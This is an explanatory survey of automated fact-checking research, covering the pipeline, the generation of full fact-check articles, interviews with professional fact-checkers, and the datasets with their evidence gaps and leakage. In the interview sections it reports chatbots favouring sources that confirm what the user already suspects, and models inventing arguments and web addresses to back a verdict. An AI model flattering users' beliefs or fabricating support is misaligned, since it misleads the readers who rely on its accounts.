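# Automated fact-checking with language models: verdicts, datasets and the evaluation of generated fact-check articles

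## What a fact-check article is and what the software is asked to write

Automated fact-checking uses software to do some or all of the work of deciding whether a public statement is true. Journalists still do most of that work by hand. Newspapers and book publishers check their own copy before it appears, while organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States check what politicians and social media users have already said in public and publish their findings. Researchers have mostly tried to automate this second kind of checking. For years they concentrated on the rating at the end of a fact-check, such as "false" or "half true". With language models, they now also aim to generate the whole article. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it can write fluent prose on instruction. However, a generated article can do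 well on automatic scores and still fall short of what a professional fact-checker would publish, partly because of how researchers have defined the task.

The *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) from the Duke Reporters' Lab, which has tracked fact-checking projects since 2014, counted 437 active ones in 116 countries and 70 languages on 1 June 2026. The field has been shrinking slightly, with 10 projects starting in 2025 and more than 30 stopping. Most teams are small. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), 61.7% of the 141 organisations surveyed had ten or fewer full-time employees. Checking one claim can take a professional several hours or even days (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*), so automating part of the work is appealing. Among organisations that responded to the International Fact-Checking Network,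 77.4% said they use AI tools for research or information gathering, and 30.7% said they use them for writing or editing.

The Network also keeps a Code of Principles, whose signatories must document and source each fact-check so that others can replicate the findings. This is why a published fact-check gives sources and reasoning along with the rating.

### One short fact-check, taken apart

In the spring of 2026 Full Fact, the UK's largest fact-checking charity, looked at a remark by Eluned Morgan, then First Minister of Wales and leader of Welsh Labour. Morgan had said that a rival party, Reform UK, had not committed to continuing free prescriptions in Wales. The remark came from a television programme the week before. It is the *claim*, the statement being checked, which is usually a single sentence with a named speaker or source.

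Full Fact found that Reform UK's Welsh manifesto did not mention prescriptions, but that the Reform candidate James Evans had promised in a televised debate on 17 March that the party would keep them free. It argued that a party can make commitments outside its manifesto, and that Reform had done so in public. Its *verdict*, the rating that a fact-checker gives to a claim (papers also call it the veracity label), was that Morgan's statement was incorrect.

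Even in an article this short, the writer has to do more than list the evidence. A reader who saw only the manifesto would side with Morgan, so the writer has to explain why a sentence spoken in a debate matters more than the topic's absence from the manifesto, and why a candidate's words count as the party's position.

Other claims fall between true and false. Full Fact also checked a Facebook post in which Harri Roberts, a candidate for the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, said that "one in six" young people in Wales are unemployed. The figure came from the unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24, which was 16.3% as of September 2025. But that rate covers only people who are available to work, so it does not give the share of all young people without a job. Full Fact called the claim "not quite right", and the party deleted the post. The verdict depended on how the unemployment rate is defined,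 so a program that only found the matching number would have rated the claim true.

### The pipeline

Researchers usually treat fact-checking as a pipeline, a series of stages in which each passes its output to the next. Vlachos and Riedel (2014) proposed an early version in *Fact Checking*, choosing the stages so that most matched problems language researchers already knew how to work on. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) gives the current order of the stages. It describes a recurring competition in which research teams work on the same fact-checking tasks with the same data.

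The first stage is to find claims worth checking. A common test is whether the general public would want to know if a claim is true. Guo and colleagues contrast the claim that over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January, which passes, with the claim that water is wet. Some researchers instead ask only whether evidence is readily available, which rules out "I woke up at 7 am today" and depends less on personal judgments of importance.

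Next, the software looks for earlier fact-checks of the same claim, because false claims keep circulating in new wording after somebody has disproved them. A match can save most of the remaining work, but Vlachos and Riedel noted that this search does not help with claims nobody has checked before.

For a new claim, the system then has to find evidence. *Retrieval* means searching a large collection, or the web, for the passages most relevant to a query, here the claim. Most systems assume their sources are reliable, whether those are Wikipedia or the top results from a search engine. They therefore establish only whether the claim agrees with those sources, which is why Guo and colleagues often prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false".

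The fourth stage is the verdict. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, describe models of textual entailment as a common component of this stage. One text *entails* another if the truth of the first makes the second true, and a classifier trained on labelled pairs of texts estimates the probability that this relation holds. Most such classifiers also detect contradiction. Vlachos (2022), in *Fact Checking as a Conversation*, used a toy example in which the claim is that the United Kingdom has ten times as many immigrants as Italy, while a table gives 5.64 million for the UK and 5.03 million for Italy in 2016. The table contradicts the claim. Published fact-checks are seldom this clear-cut, which is one reason many datasets use graded labels instead of just true or false.

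The last stage of the traditional pipeline is a *justification*, about a paragraph explaining why the claim received its verdict. Guo and colleagues regard a bare list of the retrieved evidence as a weak justification. A proper one also shows how the evidence bears on the claim, which assumptions the reasoning needs, and how the conclusion follows. They add that a good justification accurately reflects the model's own reasoning, even if the verdict is wrong. This condition comes from research on explaining software and would seem odd to journalists.

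### From ratings to written reasons

Researchers at first deliberately left the written part of a fact-check out of the task. Vlachos and Riedel defined fact-checking as assigning a truth value to a claim made in a particular context. They examined 221 statements from PolitiFact and from the fact-checking blog of the British broadcaster Channel 4, and kept 106 that they thought a checker could assess objectively. They excluded predictions and claims about cause and effect. They then aligned the two sources' ratings on a five-point scale from true to false.

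They accepted that a verdict needs an analysis to support it, and wrote that users would trust a system only if it supplied one like a journalist's. They left the analysis out anyway, because it is hard to define the correct analysis of a statement, and without a correct answer they could not score a system automatically. They also kept the journalists' analyses out of the dataset, because the wording tended to give away the verdict and a program could have done part of the task by picking up on tone.

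One of their examples illustrates the first difficulty. In 2013 George Osborne, then the British finance minister, said that real household disposable income was rising. It had grown in the latest quarter on record, but over the latest two quarters together it was down by 0.1%. The latest four quarters were worse than the four before them, yet 2012 as a whole was better than 2011. Channel 4 rated the claim half true. One competent writer might build the article around the annual figures and another around the quarterly ones, and the two articles could differ in almost every sentence while both were sound. Researchers avoided this problem for a while by setting the prose aside, but it returned once they started to generate prose and needed something to compare it with.

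In the meantime the field worked mostly on labels. *FEVER (2018)*, a large dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, also gave a practical reason for this: journalists usually explain their verdicts and name their sources, but not in a form a machine can read. The 2014 task was also too hard for the methods of the day, which had only 106 claims to learn from.

Atanasova and colleagues then presented the first study of automatically generating explanations for fact-check verdicts. They used PolitiFact articles, which tend to end with a summary of the reasons for the ruling. The body averaged 904 words and the summary 89. Given only the body, the program scored each sentence and kept the four it rated most likely to belong in a justification. The researchers had trained it by marking as correct the four sentences in each body whose wording overlapped most with PolitiFact's summary.

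One PolitiFact article given to the program checks the claim that the last major oil spill from a drilling accident in America happened in 1969. The article's body reports that the 1969 Santa Barbara spill was the country's largest by volume, at an estimated 100,000 barrels, but that two more of the world's ten largest well blowouts followed in the United States in 1970. It adds that scientists do not think volume is a good guide to damage. PolitiFact's summary uses only these points to reach its verdict of "half true". The body already contains every step of the argument, so the software only has to pick out the right sentences.

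Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, call this set-up unrealistic because a fact-check article exists only after somebody has verified the claim. By then a journalist has found the sources, decided what the claim means and worked out how the sources bear on it. Extraction is useful for shortening a finished fact-check for a hurried reader, but it cannot help anyone to produce one.

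Later work gradually reduced this dependence. *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations (2023)* still started with summarising articles, but included systems that rewrite the material in new words. Summaries improved when the claim guided them, and improved further when the system selected sentences before rewriting. The larger change came in 2024 with Zeng and Gao's JustiLM. Truong and Tian describe it as writing its justification from retrieved evidence documents, using the human article only as an extra signal during training. From then on, the software had to build an argument from sources, though still only a paragraph long.

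### The full article as a task

Sahnan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, proposed adding a stage after the justification to write the full fact-check article. They noted that fact-checkers publish articles, while the pipeline stopped at a brief explanation. They built QRAFT, a system in which several language-model agents plan, draft and edit the article. In 2026, Struß and colleagues added article writing to the CheckThat! pipeline.

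Justifications and articles differ in length, as the PolitiFact averages suggest, and also in purpose. A justification is written to defend a verdict. According to Sahnan and colleagues, fact-checkers writing an article usually also explain where the claim came from, give the background readers need, address each likely interpretation of the claim, and answer counter-arguments.

VERA Files' *Old statement of VP Sara on interim release of Duterte* (2026), a fact-check from the Philippines, illustrates the contrast. It concerns Facebook pages that falsely claimed the International Criminal Court had dismissed the case against former president Rodrigo Duterte and ordered his release. As proof, the pages used a clip of his daughter, Vice President Sara Duterte. The clip was real, but it was old and taken out of context. A one-sentence justification could point out that Duterte remains in custody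 awaiting trial. But someone who has watched the clip will want to know what she was talking about and when. If they are told only that the claim is false, the clip will still seem to prove it.

Fact-checkers sometimes write shorter pieces. Full Fact's *Quick checks*, a separate format, focus on the verdict and leave out the wider context. The research task is to generate full-length articles.

Sahnan and colleagues start from a datapoint X = {C, V, E}, where C is the claim, V is its verdict, and E is the set of *evidence documents*, the web pages and other sources used to check the claim. The system has to write an article D that fits C and V. For scoring, the researchers also have a *reference article* that a human fact-checker published about the same claim. Struß and colleagues define the task the same way, but explicitly require citations in the running text.

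V and E are both inputs. In the oil-spill case, the program would receive the claim, the rating "half true" and the documents behind it, and would write an article justifying that rating. Sahnan and colleagues assume that a fact-checker provides all of this and leave retrieval and verification out of the task, as do Struß and colleagues. The software therefore does not have to determine whether the claim is true or search the web for relevant pages on oil spills. It has to choose what to use from the handful of documents supplied, put it in order, and show how it leads to the verdict. A high score on this task is not evidence that a system can investigate. If the supplied verdict were wrong, a system that performed the task exactly as specified would produce an article arguing for the wrong conclusion.

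Investigating and writing are also harder to separate in practice than the formula suggests. For the oil-spill article, PolitiFact interviewed three scientists, and much of the case against the word "major" rests on what they said about volume and damage. Vlachos and Riedel had excluded claims that rested on personal communications because these are not online. A set of web pages may well lack those interviews, leaving the program with the journalists' verdict but without the testimony that helped them reach it.

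## What professional fact-checkers say they need

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professional fact-checkers for *Show Me the Work* about how they check claims and what they would want from software that helped. Fact-checkers commonly phone experts, as PolitiFact did for the oil-spill article. One interviewee, a Ukrainian journalist, could not verify a figure herself, so she asked environmental experts whether it was realistic.

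The interviews took place in June and July 2024 and lasted about an hour each. Three of the ten interviewees worked in Poland, and one each in Ukraine, Argentina, the United States, Ireland, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and India. Eight belonged to fact-checking organisations, and the other two were freelance investigative journalists who had spent years at such organisations. The researchers asked each person to talk through a claim they had recently checked, so that the answers would be about real decisions. They sorted the transcripts into themes and counted how many people had raised each one.

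### How fact-checkers reach a verdict and explain it

All ten fact-checkers talked about the quality of evidence. They look for primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics, the original video or the person who first made the claim. News reports are usually second best, and the Ukrainian journalist avoids citing them because the reporter has already interpreted the material. The director of a Polish organisation said he checks whether a dataset covers the right years, whether anyone has criticised its methods, how raw the numbers are, and whether it answers the question.

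Fact-checkers also weigh sources against each other as they collect them. Warren and colleagues contrast this with software that classifies each document separately as supporting or contradicting the claim. Checking the Plaid Cymru post about youth unemployment, for example, meant reading the figure and its definition together.

Graves (2017) helped produce a fact-check at a major national organisation. *Anatomy of a fact check*, which is based on that work, concludes that in unsettled moments fact-checkers rely more on factual coherence than on straightforward correspondence. Roughly, a claim passes a test of correspondence if it matches an established fact. When no single fact settles the matter, the checker can test for coherence by asking which account best fits everything known. Graves describes this practice in reply to critics who hold that political debate is too bound up with values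 for anyone to check it objectively. Full Fact's article on Welsh prescriptions seems to be a small example of a coherence test. An article of that kind has to show the reader how its sources fit together.

Warren's participants found it harder to describe how they reach a decision. Several mentioned an instinct built up over years of seeing similar claims. Colleagues then check that instinct. At one Polish organisation, the whole team must agree before an article is published. An American journalist recalled redoing a fact-check about seven times as new drafts of the story came in.

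The fact-checkers had mixed feelings about one-word labels. Readers understand "false" at once, but the Polish director complained that labels oversimplify reality. Full Fact and the Italian organisation Pagella Politica instead publish verdicts of a sentence or more, which can specify which part of a claim is wrong. The director also saw a risk in these longer verdicts, because the choice of verb can slant a sentence, which is harder to do with a single word.

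Once fact-checkers have a verdict, they have to explain it so that readers can check it. All ten participants stressed giving readers links to the sources, data and tools behind an article. One Polish fact-checker's team spells out which website to open, which database to use and which page to turn to. Three participants gave this as a reason to use free tools, since readers without a subscription cannot repeat a step that needs a paid one. The Polish director said that research can be chaotic, but the story has to go step by step. The article therefore shows readers how to reach the same conclusion and omits most of the dead ends.

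The length of the explanation depends on the verdict. For a plainly false claim, the writer explains why it is wrong and where it came from. A misleading claim usually takes longer to explain, because the writer has to accept the part that is true and then show why it does not prove the speaker's point. Three participants had dropped claims that turned out to be impossible to verify. Others would still publish, because they think readers benefit from learning that a popular belief has no good data behind it.

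The fact-checker whose articles give page numbers also described a test for the summary at the top of an article. The summary lists the arguments as bullet points and ends with the rating. If the arguments do not lead to the rating, which could happen even when every fact is right, the team stops and works on the article more.

### What they want from software

Nine of the ten wanted an explanation of the software's process, nine wanted to be able to verify its output, and nine raised replicability. They wanted to know what the tool had done, rather than get a technical account of the model. The American journalist once followed a tool's link to its documentation and found a 20-page academic paper on deep learning that she could not understand. She would have preferred to learn that the tool had searched a person's tweets from the past 12 months and filtered them by certain keywords.

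The fact-checkers also wanted explanations to point to specific pieces of evidence. For a suspect video, a Polish fact-checker asked for timestamps and screenshots of the frames that looked manipulated, which she could show to readers. For a written source, the equivalent would be the relevant passage. An American journalist would still click through to every source to check that it supported what the software had written.

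Eight participants wanted software to explain its uncertainty. Many tools give a percentage, which one Indian fact-checker found reassuring when it matched his own suspicion. Others did not know what to do with it, and the Polish director asked what the difference between 65 and 74 meant. A colleague from Poland said a bare score would make him more sceptical, but he would welcome a reason, such as that the key report came from a scientist with a record of retracted papers. Warren and colleagues add that a system should detect when it lacks the evidence for a verdict and state what is missing, so that a person can ask for it.

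Participants agreed less on whether an explanation must reflect how the software actually reached its answer, which Guo and colleagues treat as a mark of a good justification. Only three people raised the issue in a form the researchers counted as a theme. Some participants would accept a clear explanation that they could pass on to readers, even if the model worked differently. The American journalist worried that a tool might invent its methodology.

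Some of this does not apply to article writing, because the software does no search of its own to describe. It still has to show which passage supports each sentence and indicate where the documents lack information. Half of Warren's participants already used chatbots to polish their English, edit or summarise their text, but in the uses they described, a person had already done the fact-check.

### What belongs in the article

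The best interview evidence on what the whole article needs comes from Sahnan and colleagues, who spoke to four experts from leading fact-checking organisations individually for about an hour each. They first asked open questions about what a fact-check article should do and where AI might struggle. They then showed each expert a claim about the return of a conspiracy theorist's banned Twitter account in December 2023, with its verdict of "true" and the evidence. The expert described what the article should contain before seeing one that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had generated.

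Above all, the experts wanted an accurate account of the claim. A reader should finish the article knowing how true the claim is and why. They also wanted the article to explain the claim's origin, including the context in which the speaker made it and what they implied.

Their third demand was transparency. One expert wanted publicly available sources for every argument, so that readers could confirm that the article had not misrepresented the sources. Taken literally, this would exclude the interviews in PolitiFact's oil-spill article, because readers cannot check what was said in a phone call. Warren's participants, however, regard such calls as part of the job. An article that uses interviews can partly meet the demand for transparency by naming the expert and reporting what that person said, though readers then have to trust the report.

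The usual structure was to introduce the claim and its background, argue through each likely interpretation, and end with the findings. One expert also expected the article to explain why the claim was worth checking by describing where it was spreading and what harm it could do.

Most of the four fact-checkers did not know of any AI tool suited to writing fact-check articles, so they based their list of likely failures partly on experience and partly on prediction. All of them mentioned hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce convincing text that is untrue or has no source. One had seen models invent arguments and web addresses to support a verdict that the evidence contradicted, which is a particular concern when the program is given the verdict at the start.

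The experts also doubted that a model has enough world knowledge to identify why evidence is relevant. They expected it to miss context, especially the difference between what a speaker said and what they meant. One expert predicted that it would summarise the evidence when it should use it to make an argument.

### Summarising evidence and arguing from it

An invented example makes this last failure easier to see. Suppose a mayor says that burglary in her town has halved since she took office. Police recorded 400 burglaries in the year before she took office and 200 last year. In between, the police stopped counting thefts from sheds and garages as burglary and gave them a category of their own, with 180 cases last year. A fact-checker rates the claim "misleading" and gives the documents to a program, which writes:

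> Police recorded 400 burglaries in the year before the mayor took office and 200 last year. The force now counts thefts from sheds and garages separately, and it recorded 180 of these last year. The claim is therefore misleading.

This is a summary with a verdict attached. An argument would go more like this:

> The burglary figure of 400 includes thefts from sheds and garages, but the figure of 200 doesn't. Adding back those 180 thefts gives 380, so burglary fell by 5% under the old definition. Most of the apparent drop comes from the change in counting.

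The first three sentences of the summary are true, and each could have a correct citation. A careful reader could work out the rest, but a hurried one may remember only that the figure went from 400 to 200. The second version supplies the missing step, but its figure of 380 appears in none of the documents, so anyone checking the article sentence by sentence has to check the arithmetic as well as look for matching text.

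Sahnan and colleagues built this distinction into the five-point scale they later used to rate articles. An article scores 2 if it mostly summarises its evidence, 4 if it constructs arguments but their logic has gaps, and 5 only if it argues accurately from the evidence.

### The code of principles, and where organisations differ

*The commitments of the Code of Principles*, from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), sets out standards that organisations have agreed to, whereas interviews record individuals' views of good practice. Signatories must make their work replicable, use the best available primary sources, and explain why when they have to use a secondary one. They must check every key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists. Their articles must present both the evidence that appears to support the claim and the evidence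 that appears to undermine it, and disclose any interests of their sources that might affect the accuracy of the evidence.

The Network holds applicants to these rules. *IFCN's Code of Principles Transparency Report for 2020* (Orsek and Ozsoy, 2020) describes an assessment in which outside assessors judge each applicant against 31 criteria, nearly three times as many as before a revision that took effect in April 2020. Missing or inadequate sources were a common reason for rejection. The code therefore gives stronger evidence than the interviews that sourcing is a condition of professional work. However, it has no criterion for an article's order or readability, so the case for those requirements rests on the interviews.

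The code also leaves room for disagreement. Signatories explain, "where possible", why they chose a claim, and one of Sahnan's experts reported that some organisations require writers to include this explanation. Others publish without one. When the experts later rated articles, they also disagreed about acceptable evidence. Some organisations would have wanted official documents where others would accept a news report of the same facts. A generated article that relies on a newspaper might therefore satisfy one editor but need new sources for another, even if its reasoning is sound. Human-written articles also reflect their organisations' preferences, which makes it harder to use one as the standard for a generated article.

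### How much weight the interviews can bear

Samples of ten and four people are useful for learning what fact-checkers worry about and why, but they are too small to show how common each view is. If nine out of ten participants share a view, that does not mean 90% of the profession does. The counts are rough even within the sample, because Warren and her co-authors adapted their questions as they went along, so someone who never mentioned faithfulness may not have had a reason to think about it.

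The findings also depend on who took part. Warren and colleagues interviewed only in English and recruited volunteers through professional mailing lists, social media and a conference. After eight interviews they were hearing no new themes, and two more interviews confirmed this. That gives some reassurance about the range of answers, but it does not make the group representative. Sahnan's four experts are anonymous, and the paper has co-authors at Full Fact, Pagella Politica and the Spanish organisation Newtral, so it is hard to judge how independent the interviews were of the project.

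What people ask for can also differ from what would help them. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which written explanations from a disinformation detector helped lay people identify false information but did not help journalists. Those explanations may have lacked the qualities that the interviewees wanted, but neither set of interviews included a test of whether a tool with those qualities improves fact-checkers' work.

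Other interviews had mostly similar findings. In *From Trust to Truth*, Solopova (2025) interviewed fact-checkers in Germany and Ukraine, AI developers and officials. The fact-checkers wanted AI to support their work but wanted people to make the final judgment. A research team at the German broadcaster RBB had found that chatbots often made up source details such as page numbers. Ukrainian fact-checkers reported that the tools handled easy cases, which take people little time anyway, but failed on the difficult ones, where help would be welcome. The team at VoxUkraine tried several times to define a task for an AI agent based on its database of propaganda fact-checks, but found none it was ready to hand over.

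Solopova adds a complaint absent from the other two studies. The Ukrainian fact-checkers say that chatbots tend to favour sources that confirm what the user already suspects. A program that is told the verdict in advance could do the same, so the code's rule about evidence on both sides is more important for generated articles than it might be for human ones.

Work from 2026 concerns journalists more broadly. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, describes verification tools as a first check, with complex decisions left to people. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), based on interviews in Norwegian newsrooms around the 2025 parliamentary election, is a partial exception. All four managers thought AI tools had made work more efficient, and a journalist at the newspaper Dagbladet had often used them to find parties' positions on particular questions. But Dagbladet's AI manager, who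 in January had seen the election as an important chance to experiment, afterwards called the use of generative AI in a campaign problematic.

The complaints about invented sources come from people using the models of 2024 and early 2025, and say little about how often newer models make the same mistake. The editorial requirements should date more slowly, since most of them describe what a reader needs in order to check an article, whoever or whatever wrote it. From the interviews and the code, a generated fact-check article should:

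- state the claim accurately, and deal with each likely meaning of it;
- explain where the claim came from, who made it and in what circumstances;
- argue from the evidence to the verdict, without leaving the reader to supply a missing step;
- identify the source of all significant evidence in enough detail for a reader to find it and confirm that the article represents it correctly;
- use primary sources where suitable ones exist, explain any use of secondary ones, and check key points against more than one source where possible;
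- include the evidence that appears to support the claim as well as the evidence against it;
- admit what the evidence cannot settle, and name what is missing;
- make sense to a reader with no background knowledge, in an order that is easy to follow;
- explain why the claim was worth checking, if the organisation publishing the article expects this.

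## Datasets built from published fact-checks

Researchers get most of their training and test material from the websites of fact-checking organisations, where a program can collect thousands of examples without anyone rechecking the claims. The early datasets kept little more than the claim and the verdict. Datasets for generating fact-check articles also need the sources and the full text of the human-written article.

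### From rated claims to whole articles

The 2017 dataset LIAR contains 12,836 short statements from PolitiFact, each with one of six ratings. It includes details about the speaker, such as job, party and record of earlier ratings, but no evidence documents. An extension, LIAR-PLUS, added the short justifications that Atanasova and colleagues later used.

FEVER is much larger, but people wrote its claims for the dataset from sentences in Wikipedia rather than collecting them from public debate. One false claim is "Telemundo is an English-language television network", which a system can refute by finding a passage about the network. MultiFC, released in 2019, again uses real claims and contains 36,534 of them from 26 fact-checking organisations. It includes Google search results for each claim as evidence.

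*WatClaimCheck* (Khan, Wang and Poupart, 2022) uses the documents that fact-checkers cited as evidence. Its claims come from eight organisations: PolitiFact, Snopes, FactCheck.org and USA Today in the United States, Full Fact in the UK, Alt News in India, Africa Check, and the fact-checking service of the news agency AFP. For each claim, a program downloaded the organisation's article, followed its links and saved the text of the linked pages. It left out paywalled pages and anything that was not text, then dropped claims with fewer than two documents remaining. The dataset contains 33,721 claims, each with a verdict, evidence documents and the full human-written article.

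Zeng and Gao built ExClaim from WatClaimCheck in 2024. To train their system JustiLM, they used the concluding paragraphs of the human articles as justifications. In *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, Sahnan and colleagues instead used the full articles, for the 987 test claims for which they had the full text of the evidence.

They also added a harder set, AmbiguousSnopes, because the experts they interviewed said a useful system must cope with claims that are difficult even for professionals. It has 240 claims from Snopes, none rated simply true or false. About half are rated "mixture". Another third have ratings such as "correct attribution", "misattributed" or "scam", which are not really points between true and false. "Correct attribution" means that the person did say the words attributed to them, which can be easy to establish.

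| Dataset | Year | Claims | Where the claims come from | Verdict labels | Evidence | Human-written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | 2017 | 12,836 | PolitiFact | 6 | None, only details about the speaker | None (short justifications in LIAR-PLUS) |
| FEVER | 2018 | 185,445 | Written from Wikipedia sentences | 3 | Wikipedia pages | None |
| MultiFC | 2019 | 36,534 | 26 organisations, before 2019 | 2 to 40, depending on the organisation | Google search results | Full article |
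| WatClaimCheck | 2022 | 33,721 | 8 organisations, December 1996 to July 2021 | 86, also grouped into 3 | Documents the fact-checkers cited | Full article |
| ExClaim | 2024 | 6,951 (987 for testing) | WatClaimCheck, November 2008 to March 2021 | 18 among the test claims | Documents the fact-checkers cited | Concluding paragraphs, with the full article available |
| AmbiguousSnopes | 2025 | 240 | Snopes, October 2022 to August 2024 | 7 | Documents the fact-checkers cited | Full article |

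The 2026 CheckThat! competition used WatClaimCheck for training and took its test claims from ExClaim and AmbiguousSnopes. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final test set has 1,158 claims, slightly fewer than the 1,227 in the two sources combined. Each claim has an average of 7.8 evidence documents, and the reference articles average 2,105 words.

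### One record, field by field

In February 2021 a screenshot spread online that seemed to come from OpIndia, a right-wing Indian news website. It showed the climate activist Greta Thunberg in a hijab and said that her real name was Ghazala Bhat. Alt News found that the screenshot was a fake. Its article became a WatClaimCheck record, which CheckThat! Lab's *Generating Full Fact-Checking Articles* (2026) uses to explain the data to competitors. The main fields are:

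- **Claim:** "OpIndia claimed Greta Thunberg's real name is Ghazala bhat".
- **Claimant:** "Faisal Al Qasimi, Carolina Monteiro".
- **Claim date and review date:** 20 June 2016 and 6 February 2021.
- **Premise articles:** four web addresses, each paired with a file for the saved text. Two are archived tweets by people who shared the screenshot, one is a Facebook photo search, and one is a tweet that appears to be from OpIndia's editor.
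- **Reviewer name, site and address:** these identify Alt News and its article.
- **Original rating and rating:** "false", and the number 0, which stands for the broad class.
- **Review article:** a file with the text of the Alt News piece, which serves as the reference article.

Several of these details are wrong. The Emirati princess Hend bint Faisal Al Qasimi tweeted the screenshot on 5 February 2021, so the claim date is more than four years too early, and the record omits her first name. The singer who shared it is Caralisa Monteiro, not Carolina. The task page may show a record altered for illustration, but Khan and colleagues did collect most such details automatically, through Google's fact-check search tool. A program that relied on these fields would get the claim's origin wrong, which is one of the first things fact-checkers want an article to explain.

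Alt News argued mainly from the screenshot's appearance, because the font and centred text did not match OpIndia's website. The journalist made that comparison, so none of the four documents is likely to contain it, and a program cannot examine the image because WatClaimCheck keeps only text. Of the four documents, only the editor's tweet contradicts the claim, so an article faithful to this record would have to rest on OpIndia's denial. To resemble the reference more closely, it would have to include visual evidence that was guessed or taken from another source.

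### Gaps in the evidence and the labels

Truong and Tian examined 200 claims from the competition's training data and their 1,513 evidence documents. Each claim had between 2 and 94 documents, with a median of 6. The documents ranged in length from one word to more than 148,000, with a median of 867. Some files were effectively empty, and others contained only menus, cookie notices or paywall messages. Khan and colleagues had saved all the visible text on each page, including footers and recommended links, and acknowledge that their cleaning did not remove these.

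In WatClaimCheck, an empty file may stand in for the source that decided the verdict. A 148,000-word document may contain only one paragraph that the fact-checker needed, and the dataset does not mark that paragraph.

Even complete documents may not provide enough evidence for a verdict. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) rated WatClaimCheck's evidence as insufficient to justify its verdicts. They based this partly on an older Snopes dataset of the same type, in which annotators had marked whether each piece of evidence supported or contradicted its claim. The annotators found that 45.5% of the pieces did neither, although professional fact-checkers had included them. Supporting evidence was also more common than contradicting evidence, even though most of the claims were false.

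Fact-checkers link to the place where a claim appeared and to whatever the speaker misunderstood. Glockner and colleagues cite a false claim that COVID-19 vaccine production might kill 500,000 sharks. No source stated that sharks would be safe, so fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing that it depended on a false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. A document about squalene is useful only to a writer who knows that the claim depended on it. Of the 75 false claims that the researchers analysed, fact-checkers had refuted 49 by relying on this kind of connection to the claim's source, and only 20 with evidence that contradicted the claim by itself.

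Khan and colleagues' own experiments support this. They trained several models to predict the verdict and scored them by macro-F1, which averages performance over the three classes and has a maximum of 1. The best model scored 0.82 when it read the human article, and the best one using the evidence documents scored 0.58. Part of this gap is unsurprising, since the human article usually contains the verdict. The models were also small and read only selected sentences, so a current model would probably get more out of the same documents, though it still could not recover an interview or an image that the dataset left out.

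Simplifying the ratings also loses information. The simplified version of WatClaimCheck reduces 86 original ratings to "true", "partly true/false" and "false", and Truong and Tian found 23 different ratings in their sample alone. "Missing context" and "half true" call for different articles, because every word of a claim rated "missing context" may be accurate. Simplifying a rating like "correct attribution" is riskier. If a politician did say that the moon is hollow, a program that received only the label "true" might write an article arguing that the moon is hollow. WatClaimCheck keeps the original rating alongside the simplified one, so developers can avoid this error.

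The number of claims in each class is less clear. Truong and Tian count 44% of their sample as true, whereas Khan and colleagues report that false and partly true claims greatly outnumber true ones across the whole dataset. Either the sample is unusual or the two groups sorted the ratings differently. The finding by Khan and colleagues is more plausible, because fact-checkers concentrate on dubious statements. Glockner and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the 2021 claims in PolitiFact's ratings were correct. Only 67 of the 987 ExClaim test claims are rated "true", too few to show much about how well a system can write an article that confirms a claim.

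The datasets also lean towards English and towards American politics. Half of WatClaimCheck's eight organisations are American. A third of the ExClaim test claims are rated "half true", "barely true" or "pants on fire", which are ratings from PolitiFact's scale. AmbiguousSnopes comes entirely from one American website. There are exceptions, including a surge of claims about Indian politics in WatClaimCheck around 2016. But PolitiFact and Snopes mostly work where official documents are plentiful and fairly trustworthy, and a system that does well on their claims may struggle where governments publish less. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) covers French and German claims, although language models generated the justifications it evaluates.

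### Evidence that gives away the answer

Evidence *leaks* when it contains information that became available only after someone had checked the claim. The clearest case is MultiFC, whose evidence came from Google searches for claims that fact-checkers had already checked. The results often included the fact-check itself or pages repeating its conclusion. For a claim that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his estate to an LGBT group, one result came from Pinterest and began by calling the story fake news.

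Glockner and colleagues looked for web addresses and phrases that suggested this kind of leakage, and found them for 69.7% of MultiFC's misinformation claims. They then read the evidence for 100 claims where this method had found no leakage, and about a third of those had leaked evidence too. They also trained a model to predict PolitiFact ratings from the search results alone, without the claim. It predicted 59% of ratings correctly where they had detected leaked evidence and 23% where they had not, because it had mostly learned to recognise other people's verdicts in the search results.

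Wording that hints at a fact-check's rating is difficult to remove afterwards. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) removed most of it from a dataset drawn from a fact-checking website, but kept some sentences because they gave context needed to judge the claim.

WatClaimCheck should suffer less from leaked evidence, because a fact-checker can cite only what exists at the time, and so Glockner and colleagues rated it unleaked. However, Khan and colleagues downloaded the current version of each page where they could, and used an archived copy only if the page had gone. Some news pages might therefore include corrections added after the fact-check appeared. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions with known answers, searching for pages from before a cut-off date. For 41% of the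 questions, at least one page revealed the answer directly, and later updates to old pages were one of the causes.

Pages that reveal the findings of existing fact-checks affect article writing differently from verdict prediction. A writing system already receives the verdict, so it learns nothing new from a page that only calls the claim false. The larger problem is a page that repeats another organisation's reasoning, because the system can paraphrase an argument it was supposed to construct.

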